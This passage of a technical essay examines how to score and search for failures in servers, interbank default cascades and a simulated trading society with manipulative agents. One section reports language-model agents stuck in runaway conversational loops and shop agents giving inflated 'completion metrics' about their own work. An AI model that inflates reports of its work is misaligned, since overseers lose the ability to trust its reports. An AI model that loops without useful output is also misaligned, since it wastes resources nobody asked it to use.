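The main case comes from a large gaming platform. A program called a cluster manager kept a minimum number of servers active and replaced any that stopped sending regular status messages. After some servers crashed, the others became too busy to send their messages. The manager put them to sleep and woke replacements, but waking took longer than going to sleep, so the remaining servers became even busier. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed machines had recovered. Queueing delays and lost messages did not contribute to the problem.

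A tester who specified only queue length could have missed this failure. Farahbakhsh and colleagues use a more general measure, called a potential function, which gives each component's distance from its good states. This distance might be how many active servers are missing, or how many more requests there are than the server can handle in one step. A falsifier could use these distances as scores if someone can define each component's good states.

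They also prove that, under their model's assumptions, a system without such a cycle cannot have a metastable failure. A tester could use this result to decide which parts of a system need no search. It would probably rule out little in a population where every agent can message every other, because potential cycles would be everywhere.

### Recovery time as a search score

Recovery time is a margin in time, like survival time in the fishery. The 2025 queue model by Farahbakhsh and colleagues shows how well it can guide a search. Working through its equations by hand for a single burst followed by no new requests gives the number of rounds until the queue is empty:

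| Burst (requests) | With retries | Without retries |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | never | 4 |

The score rises steadily with burst size, so a search would move towards larger bursts and find the failure. But as in the fishery, the scores of safe runs don't show how close the failure is. The score is flat beyond the failure, because every stuck run is scored as the time left in the simulation. Among stuck runs, the falsifier could look for the one with the smallest trigger.

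Scoring runs by recovery time also favors large triggers that leave a lot of work behind, a problem the table's last column helps correct. Suppose the 700-request service stops completely for 300 seconds and its clients never retry. It then has a backlog of 210,000 requests and spare capacity of 300 requests a second. If it handles requests in order, goodput stays near zero for about 700 seconds because each answer arrives too late to be useful. This run breaks the five-minute deadline without any feedback loop. Subtracting the recovery time of the same run without retries isolates what the loop added, which is 1, 1, 2 and 3 rounds for bursts of 6, 7, 8 and 9 in the table.

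Such a comparison is rarely available for real outages. In October 2025, errors in an AWS database service ended at 2:40 a.m., but the full outage lasted until 2:20 p.m., according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* reports that problems with AWS's rented servers got worse after the database was restored, because the program managing those servers had relied on the database. Either a metastable failure or a large backlog could explain the long delay.

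### Runaway loops among language-model agents

Servers that run language models, like other servers, can stay overloaded after the original cause has passed. In *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026), a model server failed to recover during the 720 seconds after a burst of requests, although new calls arrived at only 60% of its capacity, because retries kept refilling its queue. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) describes a loop without retries. To avoid repeating work, a server stores its calculations for the text an agent has already sent. When too many agents are active, it runs out of room and has to redo those calculations, which slows every agent down and keeps them all active for longer. Suspending some active agents ended the slowdown far more reliably than turning new work away.

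Loops in what agents write to one another are harder to specify. The clearest documented case is in *Agents of Chaos*. A researcher who owned neither agent told Ash and Flux to answer each other's posts with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The instruction that triggered the loop stayed in force throughout, so the loop did not outlast its cause, and the formula above would pass vacuously.

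Before the experiment, an owner had shut Flux down to stop an apparent endless loop, but a person had actually been prompting the agents every few messages. During another attempt to cause a loop, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself. The confusion ended after about six minutes without outside help.

Anthropic's experimental shop is a less clear example. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* includes messages in which two agents that helped run the shop congratulate each other on "eternal transcendence" and list "ultimate completion metrics", such as a run of 12 hours 47 minutes. Anthropic says the business did much better during this phase of the experiment than before. The messages look like a loop, but they don't show what set it off or whether it reduced useful work.

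Code that permits endless loops is easier to document. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang et al., 2026) scanned 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 loops without an effective limit, in 47 projects. Fourteen were conversations between agents with no cap on the number of turns, and 17 were retry loops. These are places where the code could fail, not observed incidents. The scan excluded loops in which agents keep talking without making progress, since those cannot be identified from the code alone.

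No well-documented case seems to exist yet of language-model agents in ordinary use that kept triggering one another after a temporary cause had ended, but it is plausible that they could. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), many conversations between two models became repetitive after some steps and stayed that way, although the models had no instructions or shared memory and could write only 50 tokens at a time.

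Results for single agents suggest which measurements would help detect such a loop. In *DeLoop* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the runs in which it repeated itself and 12% of the others, so repetition is a useful warning sign. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports runaway loops in 153 of 776 runs on a banking test before a further stage of training, and in one afterwards. The looping agents made more calls, but each call was of ordinary length, so the length of individual calls may not be a useful sign. Less repetition is not always better. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested several ways of handling small models' failed calls, and the method with the highest success rate reduced repetition the least.

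A goodput requirement avoids these proxies, but someone has to decide what counts as useful work. A web server's goodput is fairly easy to count, because each request either gets its answer in time or doesn't. Agents' useful work is harder to count. Ash and Flux designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, which might be worth 60,000 tokens to an owner who wanted one, but nobody had asked for it. The tester therefore has to fix a list of tasks in advance, count each task once, and have a person or program outside the population judge the results. The tester can't rely on the agents' own reports, as the shop's "completion metrics" show.

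The outside judge's count also has to stay reliable when submissions surge. Suppose a population normally completes 100 tasks an hour. After a brief tool outage it falls into a loop, completes nothing, and submits 2,000 messages an hour as finished work. A judge that wrongly accepts 5% of them would record 100 completed tasks an hour, and the requirement would hold. With a fixed list of tasks, the judge can reject any message that does not answer an open task, and repeated submissions cannot push the count above the number of tasks on the list. Repeated attempts at the same task could still lead the judge to accept a wrong answer by chance, so the tester should also limit the number of attempts per task.

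## Interbank defaults: searching on total loss

Bank failures are easier to count than the useful work of language-model agents, because contracts state what each bank owes. A bank that can't pay its debts leaves its creditors short, and some of them may then be unable to pay their own, a chain reaction called a default cascade.

The standard model of it is a clearing rule that Eisenberg and Noe published in 2001. Each bank pays the smaller of what it owes and what it has, and what it has includes whatever other banks pay it. A bank that can't pay in full divides its payment among its creditors in proportion to their claims. Because every payment depends on the others, a program has to find them all together. It can start by assuming that everyone pays in full, then lower the payments repeatedly until they stop changing. Calafiore, Della Rossa and Proskurnikov (2026), in *Worst-Case Contagion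 in Financial Networks*, measure the result by total unpaid interbank debt:

system loss = sum over all banks of (amount owed − amount paid)

In a hypothetical example, bank A owes B 10 and B owes C 10. A holds 12 in outside assets and B holds 2. The disturbance is a shock that destroys some of A's assets.

| Shock to A | A pays B | B pays C | System loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
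| 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 8 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 12 | 0 | 2 | 18 |

A's spare assets absorb the first 2 units of the shock. For shocks between 2 and 4, A defaults but B's own assets cover the gap, so each extra unit of shock adds one unit of loss. Above 4, B defaults too and each extra unit adds two units of loss, so the kink in total loss at 4 marks the start of the cascade.

The score is flat for shocks up to 2, which all give a loss of zero, so the margin before the first default is a better guide there. Calafiore and colleagues calculate each bank's spare resources, assuming everyone pays in full, and divide them by the most that a shock of size 1 could take from that bank. The margin is the smallest result across the banks, which is 2 here.

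System loss also counts the same missing money more than once. A shock of 12 destroys 12 of assets but produces a loss of 18, because much of what A fails to pay B is money that B then fails to pay C. A search on this score therefore generally favors shocks at the start of long chains of debt. Suppose a falsifier can destroy 6 in total and may hit B's assets as well as A's. Taking all 6 from A gives a system loss of 6, while taking 4 from A and 2 from B gives only 4. The search would choose to take all 6 from A, although C receives 8 either way.

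### Fixing the loss or fixing the shock

In an ordinary stress test, a supervisor writes a scenario and calculates the damage. Reverse stress testing starts from the damage and looks for a scenario that would cause it, so it closely resembles falsification. Grigat and Caccioli (2017), in *Reverse stress testing interbank networks*, note that UK and EU rules require individual institutions to do it.

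The European Central Bank currently uses the method, and its latest results may lead to additional requirements for some banks, according to *How do you break a bank?* (van Wiggen, 2026). Some banks' scenarios substantially damaged their capital ratios but had little effect on their liquidity ratios, so a scenario that is severe by one measure can be mild by another. Some banks also considered selling portfolios to recover, which would not be feasible in a market-wide crisis. Testing one bank at a time can easily miss that problem.

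For a whole system, a tester can fix the final loss and look for the smallest shock that causes it, or fix the size of the shock and look for the largest loss. If only A can be hit in the three-bank example, both searches use the same table. A target loss of 10 needs a shock of at least 8, and a shock of at most 8 causes a loss of at most 10. But a target of 20 has no solution, because the loss can't exceed 18. A search with a fixed shock size always returns a result, even if the damage is trivial.

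Grigat and Caccioli fixed the total loss in advance and studied 44 European banks using 2015 data. They knew how much each bank lent to and borrowed from other banks in total, but not who owed whom, so they estimated the individual debts. Instead of the clearing rule, they used DebtRank, a model in which lenders mark down a loan as soon as the borrower's equity (assets minus debts) falls, even if the borrower hasn't defaulted.

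For identical banks, the model reduces to one line:

equity lost by step t = λ × equity lost by step t − 1 + outside losses by step t

Here λ is the amplification factor, and all losses are fractions of initial equity. Suppose every bank takes the same outside loss at the first step and never recovers it. With λ = 0.5, an outside loss of 5% grows to 10% after 20 steps, while with λ = 1.5, a loss of about 0.0015% reaches 10% in the same number of steps.

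Grigat and Caccioli varied a similar factor in the real network. When it was large, the smallest shock that could cause the target loss hardly depended on the target, so the choice of target mattered little. When it was below 1, a higher target required a larger shock. Amplification also concentrated the danger in a few banks. With a factor of 1.5, applying the worst-case shocks to five banks produced roughly 70% of the final losses.

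They then ranked the banks by their share of the smallest shock. Allocating 5% more capital according to this ranking reduced losses more than raising every bank's equity by 5%, provided the factor was above 1. The ranking was fairly stable. When they randomly changed each bank's equity by up to 10%, banks moved 0.80 places on average and never more than six.

Two choices in this specification limit what the search can find. First, the target applies to each bank separately, so in the main tests every bank had to lose at least 10% of its equity. A scenario that ruined 43 banks and spared one would not qualify, though a falsifier searching for a high total loss would probably rank it near the top. Second, Grigat and Caccioli measure the size of a shock by summing the squares of the step-to-step changes in outside losses. A bank that loses 10% of its equity in one step adds 0.01, while one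 that loses 1% in each of ten steps adds 0.001. The "smallest" shock therefore tends to be a gradual decline, and a tester worried about sudden crashes would need a different measure. Adaptive stress testing avoids this by searching for the most likely shock instead of the smallest.

Calafiore and colleagues limit the size of a price shock and search for the largest system loss it can cause. The banks in their model hold some of the same assets, so a fall in one asset's price can hurt several banks at once. The user sets the limit either for each price move separately or for all the moves added together. Repeating the search with larger limits gives the worst-case loss curve, which stays at zero until a default becomes possible and then rises in straight segments.

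Calafiore and colleagues prove that, for moderate shocks, every kink in this curve comes from a change in which banks default, a switch to a different worst price movement, or both. Both happened at one kink in one of their synthetic networks. The worst shock just below the kink made bank 4 default, while the worst shock just above it hit a different asset and made banks 2, 3 and 12 default instead. The total loss rose without a jump there, so a tester who recorded only the total would see the slope steepen but not that different banks had defaulted.

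### Jumps, and a worst case that no shock reaches

The curve can behave much worse once a shock is large enough that some bank's outside debts exceed everything it has, including payments from other banks. That bank then pays other banks nothing. In an example from Calafiore and colleagues, two banks owe each other 1, each has 0.6 left after its outside debts, and the shock hits only bank 1.

| Shock to bank 1 | Bank 1 pays | Bank 2 pays | System loss |
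|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1.21 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

At a shock of 1.2, bank 1 pays 0.4, which is just enough for bank 2 to pay in full. Any larger shock lowers bank 1's payment, which lowers bank 2's, which lowers bank 1's again, until bank 1 pays nothing. The loss jumps from 0.6 to 1.4 and stays there however large the shock becomes. As in the fishery, the score changes abruptly at a threshold and is flat beyond it. The score at least rises before the threshold, so a search would move in the right direction, but the earlier values don't indicate how large the jump will be.

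In another example from Calafiore and colleagues, two banks again owe each other 1. Bank 1 has 1 in outside resources and loses 2 for each unit its asset falls in price. Bank 2 has 0.5 and loses 1 for each unit a different asset falls in price. The two price falls can add up to at most 1. Calafiore and colleagues show that the loss can get arbitrarily close to 2 but never reaches it, so no run produces the worst case. The table applies their clearing rule to several ways of dividing the full shock between the two assets.

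| Share of the price fall on bank 1's asset | System loss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 |
| 40% | 0.1 |
| 49% | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 51% | 1.99 |
| 60% | 1.9 |
| 100% | 1.5 |

At exactly 50%, neither bank has any outside resources left, but each can pay the other with what it receives, so their debts cancel out. The clearing rule allows several outcomes here, and by convention the model uses the one with the largest payments. Slightly above 50%, bank 1 can't pay anything, and almost all the debt goes unpaid.

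An optimizer that starts at 40% and makes small changes will move away from the cliff at 50%, because the loss grows in that direction. It will settle at 0%, where the loss is 0.5, a quarter of what is possible. One that starts at 60% will find slightly larger losses as it moves towards 50%, but at exactly 50% the loss drops to zero.

The search result also depends on the failure threshold. If failure means a loss of at least 1.9, many shocks qualify and a falsifier can stop at the first one it finds. Raising the threshold to 2 means that no shock qualifies, so the system passes even though losses can get arbitrarily close to 2.

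A search for the maximum also needs a rule for when to stop. The loss from each shock tested is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Calafiore and colleagues also calculate upper bounds by fixing which banks pay nothing and finding the largest loss under that assumption. The two bounds can never meet when no shock reaches the worst case, so the researchers stop the search once the gap is below a chosen tolerance.

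The bounds were tight on the synthetic networks. For 25 banks and a shock twice the size at which outright insolvency becomes possible, the most damaging of 1,536 scenarios left 10.5% of interbank debt unpaid. The first upper bound was 16.8%. Dividing the possible shocks into 61 regions and bounding each separately lowered it to 10.5%, which showed that this scenario was the worst possible, up to numerical precision. For 353 banks and a shock three times the insolvency threshold, the lower and upper bounds met at 8.16%, and the upper bound took about 21 seconds to compute.

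Such a certificate is possible because the clearing rule consists of linear pieces that a program can analyze. A simulator of language-model agents has no such structure, so a tester would have only the lower bound.

In the same experiments, a falsifier that skipped the runs its monitor couldn't score would have missed many of the worst ones. The simplest way to compute the payments is a linear program, a standard optimization problem, but it has no solution when a bank can't cover its debts outside the network. In a test with eight banks and 100 random shocks at twice the insolvency size, it failed on 28 shocks. The average loss over the other 72 was 8.5% of interbank debt. Calafiore and colleagues used a slower exact method to compute the average over all 100, which was 18.1%.

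### Different scenarios, the same banks

Losses can spread between banks through fire sales as well as unpaid debt. In a fire sale, banks under pressure sell assets, which pushes prices down and imposes losses on other banks that hold the same assets. Baes and Schaanning (2023), in *Reverse stress testing*, studied fire sales using data from the 2016 stress test of European banks, assuming that each bank responds to a shock as well as it can. Their algorithm generated 10,000 worst-case scenarios, which fell into twelve families, each concentrated in a different part of Europe. The scenarios varied widely but strained the same banks. Baes and Schaanning conclude that the exact scenario is secondary as long as it puts enough stress on the most vulnerable banks.

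This suggests that the list of badly hit agents may be more useful to a falsifier than any single counterexample. If hundreds of different disturbances break the same five agents, a tester can work on those five without deciding which disturbance is most realistic.

However, the finding concerns the scenarios and provides little information about the definition of loss. The search selected every scenario for the damage it did through fire sales, so we should expect some overlap in the banks harmed. Düllmann (2019), in *Reverse Stress Testing*, a discussion of an earlier draft, points out that the banks with the largest initial losses did not have the largest fire-sale losses. A search for the largest initial losses might therefore have produced a different list.

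Düllmann also questions the cutoff. The draft evaluated 22,500 scenarios and kept the 400 with fire-sale losses above €40 billion as its worst cases, so its findings about them depend on that threshold. It mostly reported averages across the 400, which a few extreme scenarios could drive. It also required prices to move together as they had in the past, but a scenario can meet that requirement and still be implausible.

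### What a sum leaves out

Chen, Iyengar and Moallemi (2013), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Systemic Risk*, provide a general way to describe these choices. They start from a table with a row for each firm, a column for each scenario and a loss in each cell, with profits as negative losses. A systemic risk measure turns the whole table into one number. They prove that any measure satisfying their axioms works in two steps:

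1. An aggregation function turns each scenario's losses into one number.
2. An ordinary risk measure, of the kind used for a single firm, turns those numbers into a final score.

The risk measure might be the average over all scenarios or over the worst 5%. A falsifier in effect uses the maximum. The worst-case loss curve therefore has the same two steps, with unpaid debt as the aggregation function and the maximum as the risk measure.

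Preference consistency is the axiom that makes this split possible. It requires that a regulator's preference between two patterns of losses not depend on the scenario in which they occur or on what happens in other scenarios. Other axioms require that larger losses never reduce risk, that doubling all losses doubles risk, and that the risk of a mix of two outcomes never exceeds the average of their risks.

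Some reasonable scores break these axioms. Chen and colleagues note that the clearing rule violates the doubling axiom, because a bank can't default on more than it owes. The jump in the two-bank example violates the mixing axiom. Shocks of 0.6 and 2 cause losses of 0 and 1.4, an average of 0.7, but the shock halfway between them, 1.3, causes a loss of 1.4.

The simplest aggregation function is a sum, and the table shows what it can hide, using three invented sets of losses for three firms.

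| Losses | Sum of losses and gains | Sum of losses only | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 0, 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| 9, −9, 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The plain sum scores the last row as harmless because one firm's gain cancels another's loss. In Columbia Business School's *Unraveling systemic risk*, Moallemi objects that a regulator can't take money from profitable firms to save bankrupt ones. Counting only the losses fixes this, but neither sum distinguishes one firm losing 9 from three firms losing 3 each. The inequality measures from the Cleanup game would distinguish these cases, but they have the problems described there.

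Chen and colleagues also propose an aggregation function that allows for rescue. The regulator can put in outside money at a cost, and the function adds that cost to the debt left unpaid under the best possible rescue. In the three-bank example with a shock of 6, if each unit of rescue money costs 1.5, the best plan is to give A 2. A then pays 8 and B pays in full, so the total is 5 (2 in unpaid debt plus 3 for the rescue), compared with 6 without a rescue. Giving A 4 would prevent both defaults but would cost 6, the same total as no rescue.

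The timing of the money also matters. According to *Measures of Systemic Risk* (2015), most proposed measures first aggregate the outcomes and then calculate how much capital would make the total acceptable. In the three-bank example, covering the unpaid debts afterwards takes 6, but giving 4 to A before it pays B leaves no debts unpaid. A score calculated after aggregation can therefore overstate the cost of preventing a failure.

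If the aggregation function treats all agents alike, the two-step structure cannot show whether losses keep falling on the same agent, whichever risk measure is used. For example, the same agent might lose 9 in every run of one population, while a different agent loses 9 in each run of another. Both populations get the same number in every run, and so the same final score. Yet the first has the pattern that Baes and Schaanning found among European banks, and the obvious remedy is to protect that one agent. To see the difference, a tester has to keep each agent's losses from every run and compare them across runs before aggregating them.

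## A simulated trading society: specifying market breakdown

In the interbank models, losses spread through contractual debts fixed in advance. In a trading society they can also spread through conversation, because a rumor changes what agents buy and their trades move the price for everyone. *WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) simulates 100 to 2,000 agents that exchange messages over a social network and trade in a shared market for 30 days. The ordinary agents hold portfolios, receive noisy private information and follow one of five roles, such as trend follower or risk-averse investor. Fixed rules control nearly all of them. Language models control at most five agents in a society of 100 and at most ten in a society of 2,000.

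The main scenario is a pump-and-dump scheme. Harmful agents buy an asset in the first five days, promote it over the next ten, and sell once ordinary agents have bought. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know what share of harmful agents would break the society, so they first had to define "break" as a number.

### The severity score

They give each day a severity:

severity = min(reach / 0.55, max(price dislocation / 0.21, liquidity stress / 0.85))

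Reach measures how far the harmful information has spread through the society, price dislocation measures how distorted the price is, and liquidity stress measures how hard the asset has become to trade. The society collapses if its severity reaches 1 on any day. Zhang and colleagues set the three cutoffs in advance and intend them only for the simulator, not for real markets.

The paper doesn't use STL, but its score has the same form as robustness, with a minimum for "and", a maximum for "or" and a maximum over days for "eventually". Translated into STL, with the days numbered from 0, a collapse is

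eventually[0,29] (reach ≥ 0.55 and (price dislocation ≥ 0.21 or liquidity stress ≥ 0.85))

and the requirement is the same formula with "not" in front. If each predicate compares a ratio such as reach / 0.55 with 1, the robustness of the requirement is 1 minus the highest daily severity. A run that peaks at 0.91 therefore passes with a margin of 0.09.

Dividing each quantity by its own cutoff neatly avoids the scale problem, since the tester doesn't need to know how large a price dislocation can get. But it doesn't prevent masking, as four invented days show. Liquidity stress is 0.40 on all four, too low to matter.

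| Reach | Price dislocation | Reach ÷ 0.55 | Dislocation ÷ 0.21 | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 1.43 | 0.91 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 2.86 | 0.91 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 2.86 | 0.18 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 1.09 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The dislocation doubles between the top two rows, but the score stays the same because reach is the smaller ratio. In the third row the same dislocation scores only 0.18, and it would still score 0.18 if the price went to zero. A crash that doesn't spread through messages, such as one that starts with forced sales by indebted traders, cannot count as a collapse. A falsifier that searched on this score would work on spreading the message first, because making a crash worse would not raise the score until the message had spread.

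The two parts also have to be high on the same day. If reach peaks on day 14 and fades before the price breaks on day 20, neither day qualifies.

Zhang and colleagues joined the conditions with "and" because they wanted a collapse to be an event in the whole society, not one harmful act, and because prices can swing without any manipulation. But a tester could also separate manipulation from ordinary swings by running the same society without harmful agents and subtracting its price dislocation from that of the original run. The experiments already include runs with no harmful agents at every society size, so this comparison would need few if any new simulations.

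### Results by society size

For each society size, Zhang and colleagues chose six to eight harmful shares in advance, ran 12 simulations at each share, and interpolated to find the share at which half the runs collapse. They swept a fixed grid rather than using an optimizer to choose the conditions.

| Agents | Harmful share at 50% collapse | Harmful agents |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7% | 4.7 |
| 200 | 3.6% | 7.2 |
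| 300 | 3.7% | 11 |
| 500 | 3.4% | 17 |
| 1,000 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 2,000 | 2.2% | 44 |

Larger societies collapse at a smaller share of harmful agents, although the number of harmful agents needed is higher. On the fitted curve, each doubling of the society's size lowers the share needed for collapse by about 14%.

Language models contribute little to this decline. With rules controlling every agent, the share still fell from 4.75% at 100 agents to 3.0% at 1,000. When Zhang and colleagues replaced DeepSeek V3.2, the model in the main runs, with each of five others, the share started between 5.25% and 5.5% and fell to between 2.6% and 2.8%. The results are therefore mostly evidence about agents that follow rules.

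The severity score would suit a falsifier better than the fishery's floor score in one respect, because it changes well before the failure. In a separate set of runs below the collapse point, doubling the number of harmful agents multiplied peak severity by about 3.2, and doubling the size of the society roughly halved it. Extrapolating from safe runs still gave poor estimates for large societies. Zhang and colleagues predicted each society's collapse point from safe runs at the other five sizes. For 100 agents, the prediction was 4.6%, close to the observed 4.7%, but for 2,000 agents it was 1.1%, half the observed share.

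Other experiments changed how the agents interact. Doubling the average number of connections per agent lowered the collapse point by 1.7 percentage points, while making agents conform more had no clear effect. Stopping harmful messages after their first recipients kept the collapse rate below 50% at every share tested. Showing agents the prices from a market without manipulation hardly moved the collapse point. We would expect these results because the score depends heavily on reach. They don't establish that connections matter more than price feedback for a crash itself, and Zhang and colleagues note that the effect of market feedback depends on the outcome measured.

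### Moving the cutoffs

The three cutoffs are judgment calls, so Zhang and colleagues multiplied them all by factors from 0.8 to 1.2 and re-estimated the collapse points. Multiplying every cutoff by 1.1 divides every ratio by 1.1, which is the same as counting a collapse when the original severity reaches 1.1. A tester who keeps the graded scores can therefore repeat this check without running new simulations.

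| Cutoffs multiplied by | Society sizes that reached 50% collapse | Fall in collapse point per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | all six | 10.2% |
| 0.9 | all six | 17.0% |
| 1.0 | all six | 14.3% |
| 1.1 | up to 500 agents | 9.5% |
| 1.2 | up to 300 agents | 17.5% |

The collapse point falls as society size increases in every row, but the rate varies without a pattern. The bottom two rows cover fewer sizes, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

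The largest societies drop out because the tested shares don't go high enough. At 1,000 and 2,000 agents, the estimated collapse points of 3.0% and 2.2% are the highest shares that Zhang and colleagues tested. Exactly 6 of the 12 runs must therefore have collapsed at each of these shares, and with one fewer collapse there would have been no estimate. With stricter cutoffs, the sweep shows only that the collapse points lie above those shares. A falsifier would have raised the share and tried again. Leaving out the society of 2,000 reduces the fall per doubling from 14% to about 11%, so the trend doesn't depend on that one point, though its steepness partly does.

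Zhang and colleagues also scored each part of the formula separately. The social part gave the same result as the full score at all six sizes. Neither price dislocation nor liquidity stress alone reached its cutoff in half the runs at any share tested. This suggests that the study of market breakdown was in effect measuring how far a message spreads.

However, the component test is hard to reconcile with the main results. At four society sizes, at least 11 of the 12 runs collapsed at some harmful share. Every collapse requires a price or liquidity violation, so at least one of these two types must have occurred in half or more of those 12 runs. The test may have defined the market parts differently. Either way, the spread of the message seems to determine the outcome of most runs, but it is less clear how often prices or liquidity would have failed without it.

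### Other scenarios, other scores

*WolfSociety* has three more scenarios, each with its own cutoffs or formula. In one, accounts with many followers promote an asset while secretly planning to sell it. Societies collapsed when between 0.3% and 1.0% of agents were harmful, even though the price and liquidity cutoffs are higher than in the main scenario. In another, traders post large orders that they intend to cancel, and the transition to collapse came between 10% and 15%. A liquidity stress of 1 would pass the cutoff in the main scenario (0.85) but not in these two (1.45 and 1.50), so these percentages don't show which kind of manipulation is more dangerous.

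The last scenario is wash trading, in which colluding accounts trade with one another to make an asset look popular and then withdraw. Each day's fake-volume score is the smaller of the wash-trading share divided by 0.45 and the volume distortion divided by 0.80. The severity is the smaller of the highest fake-volume score so far and the withdrawal loss divided by 0.06. Using the highest score so far solves the same-day problem, because fake volume on day 12 still counts when the accounts withdraw on day 20. In STL this would be "eventually (fake volume is high and eventually, from then on, the withdrawal loss is high)".

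With harmful shares of up to 12%, no wash-trading run collapsed, and the highest severity was 0.083. That score doesn't mean the society was 92% of the way from failure, and it isn't comparable to a 0.083 in the pump-and-dump scenario. Severity is the smallest of three ratios, and the score alone doesn't show which one it was. If it was the withdrawal loss, investors lost about 0.5% against a cutoff of 6%. If it was the wash-trading share, fake trades never made up more than about 4% of volume against a cutoff of 45%, so the attack hardly took place. A falsifier would need this information because it would change different disturbances in each case.

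### What counts as a crash

Recent simulations measure price crashes in quite different ways, even though a crash looks easier to specify than the collapse of a society. Most of these simulations model an order book, the list of traders' offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet.

In *CrashGym*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compare two ways of protecting a market from a coming shock. They measure how far the price is below its earlier level at every step after the shock and add up these shortfalls, so both depth and duration count. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) use the price's deepest fall below the asset's true value within an hour, with the true value fixed at $100 in their simulator. They count a fall of 5% as a flash crash and one of 10% as severe. In *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation*,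 Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2026) look for a drop of at least 3% within five minutes that then reverses by at least half.

The table applies these rules to four invented price paths for an asset worth $100, each lasting one hour.

| Price path | Deepest fall | Total shortfall (dollar-minutes) | Fast drop with recovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops to $94 for 4 minutes, then returns to $100 | 6% | 24 | yes |
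| Drops to $94 at minute 10 and stays there | 6% | 300 | no |
| Loses $0.50 a minute from minute 10 to minute 30, then stays at $90 | 10% | 400 | no |
| Stays at $100 while all trading stops | 0% | 0 | no |

The recovery rule accepts only the mildest of the three falls. That makes sense for studying flash crashes, which are short by definition, but a falsifier that used the rule would discard every crash from which the market never recovered. Pham and colleagues had a similar problem with real Bitcoin data. Only 43 of the 66 events they collected met the recovery condition, but they kept the other 23.

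An average can hide a crash. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that the average gap between an asset's price and its true value fell steadily as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The average gap in the top row of the table is only $0.40. A market that never crashed but whose price was always off by $1 would look worse by this measure. *Stablecoin Design with Adversarial-Robust Multi-Agent Systems via Trust-Weighted Signal Aggregation* (You, Kuehlkamp and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by reporting a digital currency's largest deviation from its intended fixed price and the time it takes to recover.

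The baseline matters as much as the measure. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, a fake headline reports that a company is under investigation. The simulated agents buy or sell with probabilities that Wang and Saxena measured by showing market snapshots to three language models. This was again a sweep, with 50 runs per setting. With agents based on DeepSeek, the headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200 and 100% with 300 or more.

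US exchanges have a rule that pauses trading in large stocks when the price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a 5% band around its average over the past five minutes. In 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents, the fake headline never triggered that pause, even though the price fell 8.2% with 400 DeepSeek agents. The agents' orders arrive over about four minutes, so the average falls along with the price. A falsifier whose requirement used the same moving average would have reported no failure. Pham and colleagues instead compare the price with its highest value over the past five minutes, which doesn't fall as the price falls.

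A fixed baseline has the opposite weakness, because it counts price falls that are justified by true bad news. In one of Wang and Saxena's tests, the asset's true value falls 8% from $100, and 400 agents push the price another 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value. Measuring from the original $100 would attribute the 8% to the agents as well. Researchers can avoid this error in a simulation because they know the true value. *When Quotes Crumble* (2026) makes a similar point about order books, where offers can worsen either because a trader has withdrawn or because new information has arrived. Its simulator records which of these happened, a label that real market data lack.

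Pham and colleagues also show how much the crash rate depends on assumptions about the traders. When they asked a language model for plausible trading behavior, based on real market data, 17.6% of 500 simulated runs crashed. When they drew the behavior from broad uniform ranges instead, 0.8% crashed. Each run gets only a yes/no label, so in the second case a falsifier would need about 125 runs on average to find its first crash.

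### When trading stops

The last row of the table scores perfectly on all of these indicators. A market freeze is a different failure from a crash. In a freeze, trade stays near zero even though some buyers and sellers could still gain from it.

Prices are a poor guide to a freeze because they depend on people trading, or at least making offers. In *CrashGym*, the price is the midpoint between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell. If one side of the book is empty, the simulator keeps using the last midpoint. If every buyer left before the price had moved, the shortfall would be zero at every step, as in a calm market. This probably mattered little in Lu and colleagues' runs, where a market maker (a trader that constantly offers both to buy and to sell) reduces its offers under stress but never withdraws them all. A falsifier that could remove the market maker would soon encounter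 the problem.

The spread, the gap between the best offers to buy and sell, can improve even as a market fails. *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets* (2026) compares a healthy setting with a stressed one in a preliminary check, before its main sweep over 42 other combinations. The average spread narrowed from about 3.1 price steps to 1.75, while a measure of how often the order book lacked buyers or sellers rose from 0 to about 0.34. Presumably the average covers only the moments when both sides were present, since there is no spread otherwise. A search for wide spreads would therefore favor the healthy market over the stressed one.

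Measuring volatility can similarly miss a breakdown. *Agentic Limit Order Books* (2026) describes three phases of a simulated market. With too few agents offering to trade, the order book empties in more than 90% of runs. With too many agents crowded into too little depth, the market freezes. Between these extremes, the market works and its price keeps moving moderately. A frozen market would satisfy a requirement that only caps volatility, so the requirement also needs a lower limit.

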